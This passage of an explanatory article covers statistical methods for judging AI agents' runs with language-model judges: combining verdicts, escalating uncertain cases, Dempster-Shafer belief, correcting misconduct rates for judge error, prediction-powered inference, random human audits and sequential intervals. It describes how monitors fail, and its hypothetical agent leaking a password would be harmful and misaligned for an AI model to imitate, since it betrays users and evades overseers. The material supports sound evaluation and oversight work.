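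Voting and averaging make most sense when the verdicts are repeated measurements of the same thing, because some of the errors then cancel out. But each verdict may cover a different requirement. If an agent met four requirements and broke a fifth by leaking a password, the four successes aren't evidence that the leak didn't happen.

Meshkov (2026), in *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation*, proposes an adjustable rule for such cases. A judge gives each statement in an answer one of five grades, with weights of 1.0 ("fully" supported), 0.9 ("mostly"), 0.7 ("partially"), 0.3 ("minor") and 0 ("none"). The rule then takes a power mean of the n weights:

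M = ((w₁ᵖ + w₂ᵖ + … + wₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. Raising p moves the result towards the best grade, and lowering it moves the result towards the worst. Meshkov allows values of p from −8, the strictest, to 12.25, the most lenient.

Suppose that a judge checks five statements in an agent's final report and grades them "fully", "fully", "mostly", "partially" and "minor".

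| Rule | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Majority vote, counting "fully" and "mostly" as a pass | Pass, 3 to 2 |
| Power mean, most lenient setting | 0.94 |
| Ordinary average | 0.78 |
| Power mean with p = 0 (the geometric mean) | 0.72 |
| Power mean, strictest setting | 0.37 |
| Lowest grade | 0.30 |

Meshkov notes that evaluators usually set the pass mark between 0.7 and 0.8. The same five grades can therefore pass comfortably or fail badly, depending on the rule used to combine them. None of these scores is a probability. Choosing p means deciding how much a single bad grade should count, and that decision can't be derived from the grades.

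The adjustment can also make the score jump. If the last grade were "none" instead of "minor", any negative p would reduce the score to almost zero, so one unsupported statement would override the other grades. Meshkov sets p through a dial that runs from 0.1 to 1.0, and also applies a penalty for each "none". In this example, moving the dial from 0.45 to 0.50 raises the score from almost zero to 0.58.

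The evidence that the power mean improves verdicts is weak. Meshkov compared the scores with human ratings of summaries and dialogue, using GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. Replacing the power mean with an ordinary average lowered the correlation with human ratings by at most 0.008. Reducing the number of grades from five to two made more difference. It cut the correlation from 0.48 to 0.24 for a summary's relevance, but slightly raised it for dialogue.

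The best setting also depended on the task. Lenient settings best matched people's ratings of whether summaries were faithful to their sources. In GLEAN, the lowest of several guideline ratings predicted a correct diagnosis better than their average did (AUROC 0.94 versus 0.90 for the larger model). This makes sense if one serious conflict with a guideline is enough to show that a diagnosis is wrong, while people rating a summary tend to forgive an isolated error. Neither study tested a rule for detecting misconduct.

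### Dropping the uncertain verdicts

Some scoring systems let a judge answer "unsure" and then leave those answers out of the score. Meshkov points out that this can inflate the score. If a judge answers "yes" to two of five requirements and "unsure" to three, the score is two out of two, or 100%. Counting "unsure" as half a success gives 70%, and counting it as a failure gives 40%. If every answer is "unsure", leaving them out produces no score.

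Dropping "unsure" answers can also raise the score when the judge becomes less certain about a failure. Two "yes" answers and one "no" give a score of 67%. If the judge changes the "no" to "unsure", the score rises to 100%, although the evidence for success hasn't improved.

An uncertain verdict is a missing outcome, so the worst-case range used for lost transcripts also applies. If two of five requirements were judged met and the other three verdicts are uncertain, the share that the agent met lies between 40% and 100%. Dropping the uncertain verdicts assumes they are missing at random, which is hard to defend when judges are most often unsure about difficult cases. An evaluator who reports the score should at least include the number of uncertain verdicts.

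### Accepting confident verdicts and escalating the rest

An evaluator can pass uncertain cases to a better judge instead of dropping them. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JEV-as-a-Judge* with JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible label and no explanation. They treated the highest probability as JEV's confidence and kept JEV's verdict if that confidence reached a threshold. Otherwise, GPT-6 Astra, which cost 277 times as much per judgement, judged the case independently.

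The pair judged 1,610 comparisons between two answers, using a threshold of 0.9 that was fixed before the test. GPT-6 decided 31% of them, and these contained 85% of JEV's errors. The pair was right 93.4% of the time and GPT-6 alone 92.5%, and the pair cost 41% as much. It could beat GPT-6 because the two judges made different mistakes and JEV's were mostly among its less confident verdicts.

The saving depends on how good the cheap judge is. In a live test on 570 comparisons, mostly of answers to hard mathematics, science and coding questions, JEV alone was right 76% of the time and GPT-6 90%. The combination matched GPT-6's accuracy, but it escalated 74% of cases to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the cost.

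Escalation can't correct an error that both judges make. On one hard benchmark, GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 75 comparisons that JEV got wrong, so the other 15 would stay wrong at any threshold. Li and colleagues tested judges only on finished answers, so the results may not hold for long runs.

Ba and colleagues tried a similar approach with panels. They scored each majority verdict for risk using how divided the panel was and how far each judge's confidence departed from what the other judges' answers predicted. Where they had the data, they also used how much the verdicts changed when they reordered the answers or reworded the instructions. Accepting only the half of the verdicts with the lowest risk reduced the average error rate from 27% to 15%. A simpler score, based on how close the panel's average probability was to 50%, reduced it to 17%, so most of the improvement did not require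 the more complex score.

### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

Escalation works only if judges tend to be less confident when they are wrong. Across 4,850 items on three benchmarks, JEV was right 55% of the time when its confidence was below 0.6 and 98% of the time when it was 1. On the hard benchmark, 12% of JEV's errors had a confidence of 0.9 or more, compared with 25% of GPT-6's and 68% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. But GPT-6's confidence distinguished its right verdicts from its wrong ones better than JEV's did on that benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.75.

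A judge's confidence can also be informative on one task but not on another. When Li and colleagues asked judges to find false claims in 200 answers without any reference material, GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels 56% of the time, although its average confidence was 0.96. JEV's figures were 53.5% and 0.91. JEV's confidence identified its errors no better than chance, so a confidence threshold would not have helped. Elaborate writing also misled JEV. Among its verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, 1.5% were wrong when the better answer was more elaborate, and 7.9% were wrong when the worse answer was.

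Rescaling JEV's probabilities with a constant fitted to labelled examples improved them on one benchmark and worsened them on two others. The fitted constants adjusted the probabilities in different directions, because JEV had been underconfident on one task and overconfident on the others.

Some apparent overconfidence comes from errors in the reference labels. When a member of the research team rechecked disputed labels among 240 answers, the number of errors attributed to JEV fell from 30 to 10, and the number attributed to GPT-6 fell from 32 to 4.

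An evaluator therefore has to choose the threshold using labelled examples from the task at hand, and allow for chance variation in those examples. Li and colleagues simulated choosing a threshold that appeared to lower accuracy by at most two percentage points compared with using GPT-6 alone. The real loss exceeded two points in 40–50% of the simulations. When they required a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points, the real loss exceeded that limit in only about 5% of simulations with roughly 100 labelled examples.

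### Keeping ignorance apart from probability

A probability of 50% can mean that there is strong evidence on both sides or hardly any evidence. Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, distinguishes these cases with two numbers. Belief is the share of the evidence that supports a claim. Plausibility is one minus the share that contradicts it, and the gap between the two numbers represents ignorance.

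*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a policy brief about forecasts of AI catastrophe, explains this with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and you have to estimate how likely a star is on the next roll.

- **Belief is 1/6**, because only one face certainly has a star.
- **Plausibility is 4/6**, because the three unseen faces might have stars too.
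- **A probability estimate might be 1/3**, if you assume that the unseen faces resemble the ones you have seen.

The 200 lost transcripts in the earlier example are like the unseen faces. For a run picked at random from the 1,000, the belief that it contains misconduct is 4% and the plausibility is 24%. These are also the worst-case limits on the rate. However, Lohn cautions that belief and plausibility are not always valid limits on a probability after an evaluator combines conflicting sources.

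Lohn also describes two witnesses, one 80% reliable and the other 75% reliable, who accuse different people. The same reasoning applies to two judges who disagree about run 412. Judge A is 80% reliable and reports misconduct. Judge B is 75% reliable and reports none. "Reliable" has a special meaning here. With probability 0.8, Judge A's report is sound and therefore true. With probability 0.2, it provides no information, although it might still be true by luck. If the judges' reliabilities are independent, there are four cases:

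| Case | Calculation | Share | What it implies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both reliable | 0.80 × 0.75 | 0.60 | Impossible, because they contradict each other |
| Only A reliable | 0.80 × 0.25 | 0.20 | Misconduct |
| Only B reliable | 0.20 × 0.75 | 0.15 | No misconduct |
| Neither reliable | 0.20 × 0.25 | 0.05 | Unknown |

Dempster's rule discards the impossible case and divides the others by the remaining 0.40. Misconduct gets 0.50, no misconduct gets 0.375, and 0.125 stays unknown. The belief in misconduct is therefore 50% and the plausibility 62.5%. Yager's rule, which Lohn also describes, treats the conflict as ignorance and gives a belief of 20% and a plausibility of 85%.

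Neither result uses the base rate. If the evaluator knows that 3.5% of such runs contain misconduct, Dempster's rule can combine this with the two reports as a third source. Belief and plausibility then both fall to 4.3%. They become equal because the base rate divides all the probability between misconduct and no misconduct, leaving none unassigned. Omitting a known base rate can therefore matter more than the choice between the two rules.

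The result also depends on what a source's number means. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a combined belief of 32%. If they represent confidence that no catastrophe will happen, it gives 4.2%. A judge's report of "20% misconduct" is ambiguous in the same way, so an evaluator should ask how strong the evidence is both for and against misconduct.

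Both rules assume independent sources. When two experts have assessed the same evidence, Lohn suggests a method closer to averaging, which gives a figure between their two assessments. This may often apply to two judges who read the same log.

### Zadeh's objection

Dempster's rule can produce a strange answer when sources conflict strongly. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh made this objection in a 1984 book review, with an example about two doctors. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* works through a version in which one source gives 0.9 to diagnosis A and 0.1 to diagnosis C, while the other gives 0.9 to diagnosis B and 0.1 to C. They agree only on C, which gets 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the other 0.99 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales the remaining 0.01 up to 1, so it makes C certain even though each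 source gave it only 0.1.

Multiplying the two sets of probabilities, as Bayes' rule would for independent sources, gives the same answer. Each source gave zero probability to the other's preferred diagnosis and so ruled it out. If both are right, only C is left. One reply to Zadeh is therefore that the inputs are at fault, and that evaluators should check how much the sources conflict and discount unreliable ones before combining them. Even a small discount changes the result a lot. If each source is treated as 90% reliable, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 41% each to A and B and 13% to C.

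*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* disputes this defence, arguing that no theory determines in advance how much conflict is too much and that two equally reliable sources can conflict strongly. Rolf Haenni offered another defence in 2005 by changing the assumptions of the example. In the reworked version in R Project's *Zadeh Example*, both main diagnoses keep a plausibility of 0.99 and the third falls to 0.019. Critics replied in *DSmT* that Haenni had solved a modified problem and left the original one open.

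Other researchers changed the rule. Yager's version would assign the 0.99 to ignorance. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes Philippe Smets's proposal to leave the conflict undivided and allow that the truth may not be on the list. This possibility matters when judges are choosing among explanations for an agent's behaviour, because the right explanation may be one that nobody offered.

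The defenders of Dempster's rule are right that its answer follows from the inputs, but evaluators rarely have grounds for setting an input to exactly zero. A conflict of 0.99 is a reason to investigate the judges and the list of explanations before trusting any combined figure. The evaluator should report the amount of conflict with the result, because the combined figure doesn't show it.

### How probable must misconduct be before an evaluator acts?

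A probability becomes a decision only when the evaluator compares the costs of being wrong. Suppose that a false alarm costs F, a miss costs M, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of misconduct is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not acting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is cheaper when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a false alarm wastes five hours of work and a miss causes damage equivalent to 20 hours, the evaluator should act when the probability of misbehaviour is above 20%. In the first example, a single flag, at 40%, is enough. If acting means suspending a customer's service, the two losses might be reversed, which would raise the threshold to 80%. Two independent flags, at 92%, would then justify acting, but a flag and a copy of it, still at 40%, would not.

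Escalation adds a third option. Suppose that a human review costs R and always finds the truth. Acting without a review is cheaper than reviewing when (1 − p) × F is less than R, and passing the run is cheaper when p × M is less than R. Review is therefore the best choice when

R ÷ M < p < 1 − R ÷ F

With F = 5, M = 20 and R = 1, the evaluator should pass runs with a probability of being bad below 5%, review those between 5% and 80%, and act on those above 80%. A run with one flag goes to review, and so does a run with one flag and one pass, which has a probability of 6.4%. Two independent flags justify acting at once. If reviewers make mistakes, review is less useful and the range for review shrinks.

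These thresholds require probabilities that match real frequencies, so an evaluator can't apply them directly to a judge's stated confidence. The evaluator may also struggle to estimate how serious each kind of error is. Li and colleagues avoided that estimate by limiting lost accuracy instead, but their limit treats all errors as equally serious.

When the evidence supports only a range, the decision is clear if the whole range lies on one side of the threshold. Without a base rate, Dempster's rule gave a range of 50% to 62.5% for the two conflicting judges. That is above a threshold of 20% and below one of 80%, so the evaluator could decide under either threshold without narrowing the range. With the base rate included, the figure was 4.3%, so an evaluator using the 20% threshold should leave the run alone.

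## How is an unreliable judge's count turned into a rate of behaviour?

The Bayes' rule calculations started from a base rate of 3.5%, but an evaluator usually has to estimate that rate from the judge's own flags. This takes one line of algebra if the evaluator knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity. It is harder to measure those two values well enough and to know whether they still hold for the agent under test.

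### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A judge flags some bad runs correctly and some clean runs by mistake. If θ is the true rate of misconduct, the law of total probability adds the two groups together:

share flagged = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is the Youden index (J). Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges.

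If the judge that raised the 80 flags in 1,000 runs has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the estimated rate of bad runs is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.85, or about 3.5%. On these figures, about 48 of the 80 flags are false alarms and 32 are correct, and the judge missed three or four bad runs.

The estimate changes a lot if the specificity is slightly different:

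| Specificity | Estimated rate of misconduct |
| --- | --- |
| 0.97 | 5.7% |
| 0.95 | 3.5% |
| 0.93 | 1.2% |
| 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.91 | −1.2% |

A negative estimate means the judge flagged fewer runs than its false alarms alone should have produced. Either chance reduced the number of flags or the assumed specificity is too low. Lee and colleagues' software replaces negative estimates with zero, which can hide the problem.

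### Why small errors in specificity matter so much for rare behaviours

When misconduct is rare, the estimate depends much more on the judge's specificity than on its sensitivity, because specificity applies to the clean runs and nearly all runs are clean. In the example, a one-percentage-point error in specificity moves the estimate by (1 − θ) ÷ J, or about 1.1 points. The same error in sensitivity moves it by θ ÷ J, or about 0.04 points. An evaluator could be wrong by ten points about the share of misconduct the judge catches and still get nearly the same estimate.

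Measuring specificity to within one or two percentage points takes many labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often two reviews of a scientific paper raise similar points. Its judge was right on 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs in the calibration set, a specificity of 96.8%. But three errors in 94 are compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 1% to 9%. If a judge whose false-alarm rate was this uncertain flagged 8% of an agent's runs, the corrected rate could be anything from zero to about 8%.

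With fewer labels, the correction can fail completely. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether the titles that language models recommended were in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the specificity was estimated from only three labelled titles, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The paper kept the raw rates as its main result.

Real judges can also be much worse than the one in the example. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) had experts label 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents and compared their labels with those from 12 language-model judges. One question was whether the agent had done something unnecessary that could have unintended side effects. Only about 7% of the side-effect flags from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, were right.

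Low sensitivity causes the opposite problem, a large undercount. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring a commercial transaction agent caught about a fifth of the known defect patterns. If it caught defective conversation turns at a similar rate, a reported defect rate of 10% would mean a true rate of roughly 29% to 56%. The paper presents this range only as an illustration, because the one-fifth figure measures how often the judge caught defect patterns, not individual defective turns.

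### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected estimate:

variance ≈ [A + B + C] ÷ J²

- A = p(1 − p) ÷ n
- B = (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ m₀
- C = θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ m₁

Here p is the share of runs flagged, n is the number of runs judged, and the calibration set contains m₀ clean runs and m₁ bad ones. Part A is the chance variation in the number of flags, B is the uncertainty about the specificity, and C is the uncertainty about the sensitivity. All three are divided by J², so a weak judge makes them larger.

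Suppose the calibration set contains 100 clean runs and 100 bad ones. An estimate of 3.5% then has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 2.7 percentage points. Part B accounts for 86% of the variance and part C for 0.2%. Lee and colleagues' 95% interval, which adjusts for small samples, runs from 0% to 8%. Judging an unlimited number of new runs would reduce the standard error only to 2.5 points, because the uncertainty about specificity would remain.

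It would be better to label more clean runs and fewer bad ones. For judges with low error rates, the best ratio is approximately

m₀ ÷ m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) ÷ (1 − sensitivity)]

In the example, this ratio is 11.5 × 0.71, or about 8 clean runs for each bad one. Using the 200 labels on 178 clean runs and 22 bad ones reduces the standard error to 2.1 points. The evaluator doesn't know the error rates in advance, so Lee and colleagues first label about ten runs of each kind and use the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

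The rule assumes that the evaluator can find bad runs to label. If 3.5% of runs are bad, a random sample would need about 620 runs to yield 22 bad ones. Searching only the runs that the judge flagged would exclude every bad run it missed and make its sensitivity look perfect.

The evaluator could also ignore the judge and use only human labels. If people label 200 runs chosen at random and count the misconduct, the standard error is 1.3 points, about half that of the corrected estimate with equal numbers of clean and bad runs. By Lee and colleagues' criterion, the judge in the example would need a specificity above about 97.6% for the correction to beat the same number of human labels, even with unlimited runs to judge. They also tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. None was accurate enough to beat human labels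 alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

The correction removes bias but adds noise, so it can make a fairly good judge's results worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by estimated win rate, using 100 different random splits of the data. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw rates never produced the correct order, while the corrected rates did so in 37 splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw rates produced the correct order in 86 splits and the corrected rates in 46. When they used 40% of the data for calibration instead of 10%, the correction helped GPT-4.1 too: the corrected rates produced the correct order in 75 splits and the raw rates in 61.

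### Prediction-powered inference

A more efficient approach measures the judge's average error directly, without estimating its sensitivity and specificity. This is prediction-powered inference, or PPI:

1. The judge labels all the runs.
2. The evaluator picks some of the runs at random, and people label those as well.
3. In this sample, the evaluator subtracts the share that people labelled as misconduct from the share that the judge flagged. The difference is the judge's average overcount.
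4. The evaluator subtracts the overcount from the share that the judge flagged in the remaining runs.

Suppose the judge flags 80 of 1,000 runs, and people label a random sample of 200 further runs from the same agent. The judge flags 16 of the 200, and people find misconduct in 7. The judge overcounts by 9 in 200, or 4.5 percentage points, so the estimated rate of misconduct is 8% − 4.5% = 3.5%.

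A refined version called PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them:

estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (judge's share in the other runs − judge's share in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it does not use the judge's flags. If the judge had flagged 20 runs in the sample instead of 16, that would suggest that the sample happened to contain more misconduct than usual. The estimate should then fall, but not by much, because most of this judge's flags are false alarms. PPI would reduce it from 3.5% to 1.5%. PPI++ uses the λ that minimises the variance, here about 0.33, and would reduce it to 2.8%.

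Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. Applied to this example, with 200 random human labels and 1,000 other runs, their formulas give the following standard errors:

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 2.1 |
| PPI | 1.8 |
| Human labels alone | 1.3 |
| PPI++ | 1.1 |

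For this rare behaviour, only PPI++ improves on ignoring the judge. Its estimate is about as precise as one from 277 human labels alone, so adding the judge's labels helps about as much as adding 77 human labels.

Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples for any judge that is informative but imperfect. The gap is largest for weak judges. In simulations where the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the correction's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. They also used Chatbot Arena votes to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, with human labels for a tenth of the data. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with the correction, out of a possible 100.

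PPI++ gains this precision by using the share of misconduct in the labelled sample, which the Rogan-Gladen correction does not use. This helps only if the labelled runs are representative of the others. Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled runs are a random sample from the same data and leave other cases to future work.

### Do a judge's error rates carry over to another agent?

Evaluators often want to reuse labels from an earlier agent when correcting the judge's count for a new one. Suppose the earlier agent misbehaved in 20% of its labelled runs, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both agents. The judge would have flagged 22% of the earlier agent's runs, an overcount of two points. Subtracting two points from the 8% of runs it flagged for the new agent gives 6%, although the true rate is 3.5%. The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 3.5%, because it takes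 only the judge's error rates from the old data.

Lee and colleagues prove this in general. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, their correction has no systematic bias when the share of true cases changes, apart from the error in estimating those two numbers. In their simulation, the true rate was 50% in the new data and ranged from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. The correction stayed accurate throughout, but PPI was biased whenever the two rates differed.

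This is useful for comparing many models, because people need to label only one model's output. But the correction then works only if the judge is equally good at judging every model. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* makes a similar assumption when it applies error rates from pairs involving AI reviews to pairs of human reviews. The researchers call the assumption plausible but untested.

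Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when two models are assumed to share the same judge error rates but don't. Under that assumption, the correction divides the difference between the models' raw scores by J. If J = 0.25, the correction multiplies the raw difference by four, including any part that arises because the judge is less accurate on one model's answers than on the other's.

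Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and had to decide whether it led to the correct one. The answer key supplied the truth. On the biology questions, both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's reasoning. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points:

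| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw difference already favoured the worse model, and the shared correction multiplied it by 2.6 with Mistral Large and by 1.9 with Gemma 4 31B. The corrected 95% intervals excluded zero, so an evaluator would have been confident that the worse model was better. Using separate error rates avoided this false confidence but gave intervals around 100 points wide. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overstated the difference between them.

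An evaluator can check for this by comparing J between the models, but the shared correction can mislead even when the models pass. On the mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in J, and the true difference between the models' results was only 0.3 points. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. The check also requires human labels for every model, which removes much of the saving. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

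### Why the error rates change from one agent to another

A judge can have different error rates for two agents even if it cannot identify which agent it is judging. Ameur and colleagues point out that a judge's accuracy may depend on features of the run, such as its length, the type of task and the number of tool calls. If two agents produce different kinds of run, the judge's average error rates will differ between them.

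They derive the resulting bias. If s₀ and t₀ are the judge's sensitivity and specificity in the calibration set, and s and t are its averages on the new agent's runs, then with enough data the corrected estimate misses the true rate by

bias = [θ × (s − s₀) + (1 − θ) × (t₀ − t)] ÷ J₀

where J₀ = s₀ + t₀ − 1. Suppose that a new agent also misbehaves in 3.5% of runs, but it writes longer logs, and the judge's specificity on them is 0.93 instead of 0.95. The judge will flag about 9.9% of its runs. A correction that uses the old error rates gives 5.8%, so the new agent appears to misbehave much more often than the old one when there is no difference. Two agents swap places in a ranking whenever the difference between their biases exceeds the true difference between them and works against the better agent.

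The evidence that error rates vary this much is the analysis of web-browsing agents mentioned earlier, which used the labels that Lù and colleagues published. The table gives the share of successes that each judge recognised in the shortest and longest thirds of the runs:

| Judge | Shortest runs | Longest runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AER | 84.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.6% | 47.7% |

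The analysis then corrected each agent's success rate with error rates measured on the other agents. The corrected rates ranged from 9.7 points too high to 18.6 points too low. The judges are old, and Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis. Length may not be the cause, but the correction fails if sensitivity differs between agents for any reason.

Ameur and colleagues simulated four agents whose runs differed in this way. They gave the correction exact values for the judge's average error rates, so none of its errors came from a small calibration set. It still missed one agent's true rate by 24.5 points on average, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked the agents correctly in 250 repetitions. The researchers designed the simulation to produce this problem, so it shows how large the errors can be but doesn't measure how often they occur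 in practice.

The mathematics in the two papers is compatible. Lee and colleagues are right that the correction works when the average error rates stay fixed, and Ameur and colleagues describe when those rates change. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a response's length or style could affect a judge, and suggest measuring the judge's error rates separately for different kinds of response, such as short and long ones. This takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated this approach with 48 kinds of run, defined by length, task and use of tools, and required at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures of each kind. With 600 labels, the kinds that met this requirement covered only 21% of the new runs, and the average error was 18.8 points. With 4,800 labels, they covered 80%, and the average error was still 7.7 points.

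An evaluator who reuses a judge's error rates should therefore have to show that they still apply. Using the same judge with the same instructions is not good evidence that they do.

### Checking a random sample of the new runs

The more reliable solution is to have people check a random sample of the new agent's own runs. The evaluator can sample some kinds of run more often than others, as long as every run has a known, nonzero chance of being chosen.

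Suppose that each of the 80 flagged runs has an 80% chance of a human check and each of the 920 unflagged runs has a 10% chance. Reviewers find misconduct in 26 of the flagged runs they check and one of the unflagged ones. Dividing each count by the chance of a check accounts for the unchecked runs and gives an estimated total of 26 ÷ 0.8 + 1 ÷ 0.1 = 42.5 runs, or about 4.3% of the 1,000. The estimate becomes noisy when the chance of a check is small, because a single case can then make up a large share of the total, as the unflagged case does here by contributing 10 of the 42.5 runs.

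Predictions can reduce this noise. In the method that Ameur and colleagues recommend, called augmented inverse-probability weighting, a statistical model predicts the probability of misconduct in every run from the judge's label and the features of the run. Each run then contributes

prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ chance of a check

if someone checked it, and only the prediction if nobody did. The estimate is the average over all runs. If a run has a one-in-ten chance of a check, its prediction error counts ten times when the check happens and not at all otherwise, so on average it counts once. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the predictions are poor, and good predictions make it more precise. When every run has the same chance of a check and the prediction depends only on the judge's label, the method is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples.

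Checks are most useful where the human label is hardest to predict. If a run has probability q of being misconduct, the best probability of checking it is proportional to √(q(1 − q)), capped at 100%. With the earlier figures of 40% for a flagged run and 0.4% for an unflagged one, the evaluator should check flagged runs about eight times as often. The evaluator can estimate these probabilities from a small first round of random checks.

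In the four-agent simulation, this method reduced the largest average error from 24.5 points to less than 0.3, and about 94% to 95% of its 95% intervals contained the true value. In the simulation with 48 kinds of run, checking a random 12% of the new runs gave an average error of about two points. The paper does not report how many new runs there were, so it is unclear whether this took fewer labels than the 4,800 in the calibration set.

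The guarantee comes from how the evaluator selects runs and requires no assumption about the judge, so Ameur and colleagues prefer random checks to their other method, which compares three judges without human labels. The reviewers still have to be right, and the researchers have not yet tested the method on real agents with live judges.

### Looking at the results before the checks are finished

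Human checks are expensive, so an evaluator may want to look at the confidence interval after each one and stop when the answer seems clear. Ordinary confidence intervals aren't valid when used this way. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate when the evaluator looks once, after a number of checks chosen in advance. Each further look adds another chance of a miss, and an evaluator who stops when the result looks decisive is more likely to stop at a miss.

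Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 evaluations and recalculated the interval after each of 3,000 runs. The ordinary 95% interval contained the true rate every time in only 53.5% of the evaluations. An anytime-valid interval, which is designed to be checked repeatedly, did so in 99.5%.

*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) builds such intervals from a series of imaginary bets. For each candidate rate, the evaluator starts with £1 and bets that the candidate is wrong. If the candidate is right, the bets are fair and the money doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches £20 to one in 20. The evaluator rejects a candidate if the money reaches £20, and the remaining candidates form the 95% interval. The true rate therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being rejected, however often the evaluator checks the results.

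For example, suppose people check every run and the candidate rate is 1%. The evaluator could use a bet that multiplies the money by 5.95 when a run contains misconduct and by 0.95 when it doesn't. This is fair if the rate is 1%, because 0.01 × 5.95 + 0.99 × 0.95 = 1. After 40 runs with three cases of misconduct, a starting £1 has become 5.95³ × 0.95³⁷, or about £32, and the evaluator can reject 1% as too low. A second set of bets rejects candidates that are too high. The evaluator may change the size of the bets, but must set each one before seeing its result. If people check only a sample, the bets use the weighted values from the random audit. *CELEUS* (2026) uses the same principle to test claims about a model's average error, with at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting a true claim.

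Anytime-valid intervals are wider than ordinary ones, as they were on average at the end of Ameur and colleagues' simulation. Choosing carefully which cases humans check recovers some of the lost precision. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines such intervals with checks concentrated on the cases where human labels are hardest to predict. On Chatbot Arena data, this method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval ten points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

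The guarantee also requires the true rate to stay the same. Ameur and colleagues' version covers a single unchanged agent whose tasks arrive independently, so it doesn't cover groups of related tasks, and the evaluator should start a new interval whenever the developer updates the agent.

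## Can judges be checked when nobody has the right answers?

The corrections in the last section all used some runs whose correct labels were known. Sometimes there are no such runs, because experts are too expensive or the runs are too long and technical for them to label reliably. An evaluator can still learn something from how often judges agree. If two judges flag many of the same runs and don't make the same mistakes, those runs probably contain misconduct. With three or more judges, the evaluator can use this reasoning to estimate each judge's sensitivity and specificity, as well as the prevalence of misconduct.

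Statisticians call these methods latent class models because they treat the true label as a hidden class and infer it from the judges' labels. Most assume conditional independence, meaning that the judges' labels are independent of one another given the true label. This assumption often fails for language models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) estimate that their ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

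### Three judges

Suppose that an agent misbehaves in 20% of its runs and three judges label all of them. The evaluator doesn't know the 20% or the first three columns of numbers in this table:

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden index (J) | Share flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 90% | 0.8 | 26% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 0.7 | 24% |
| C | 70% | 90% | 0.6 | 22% |

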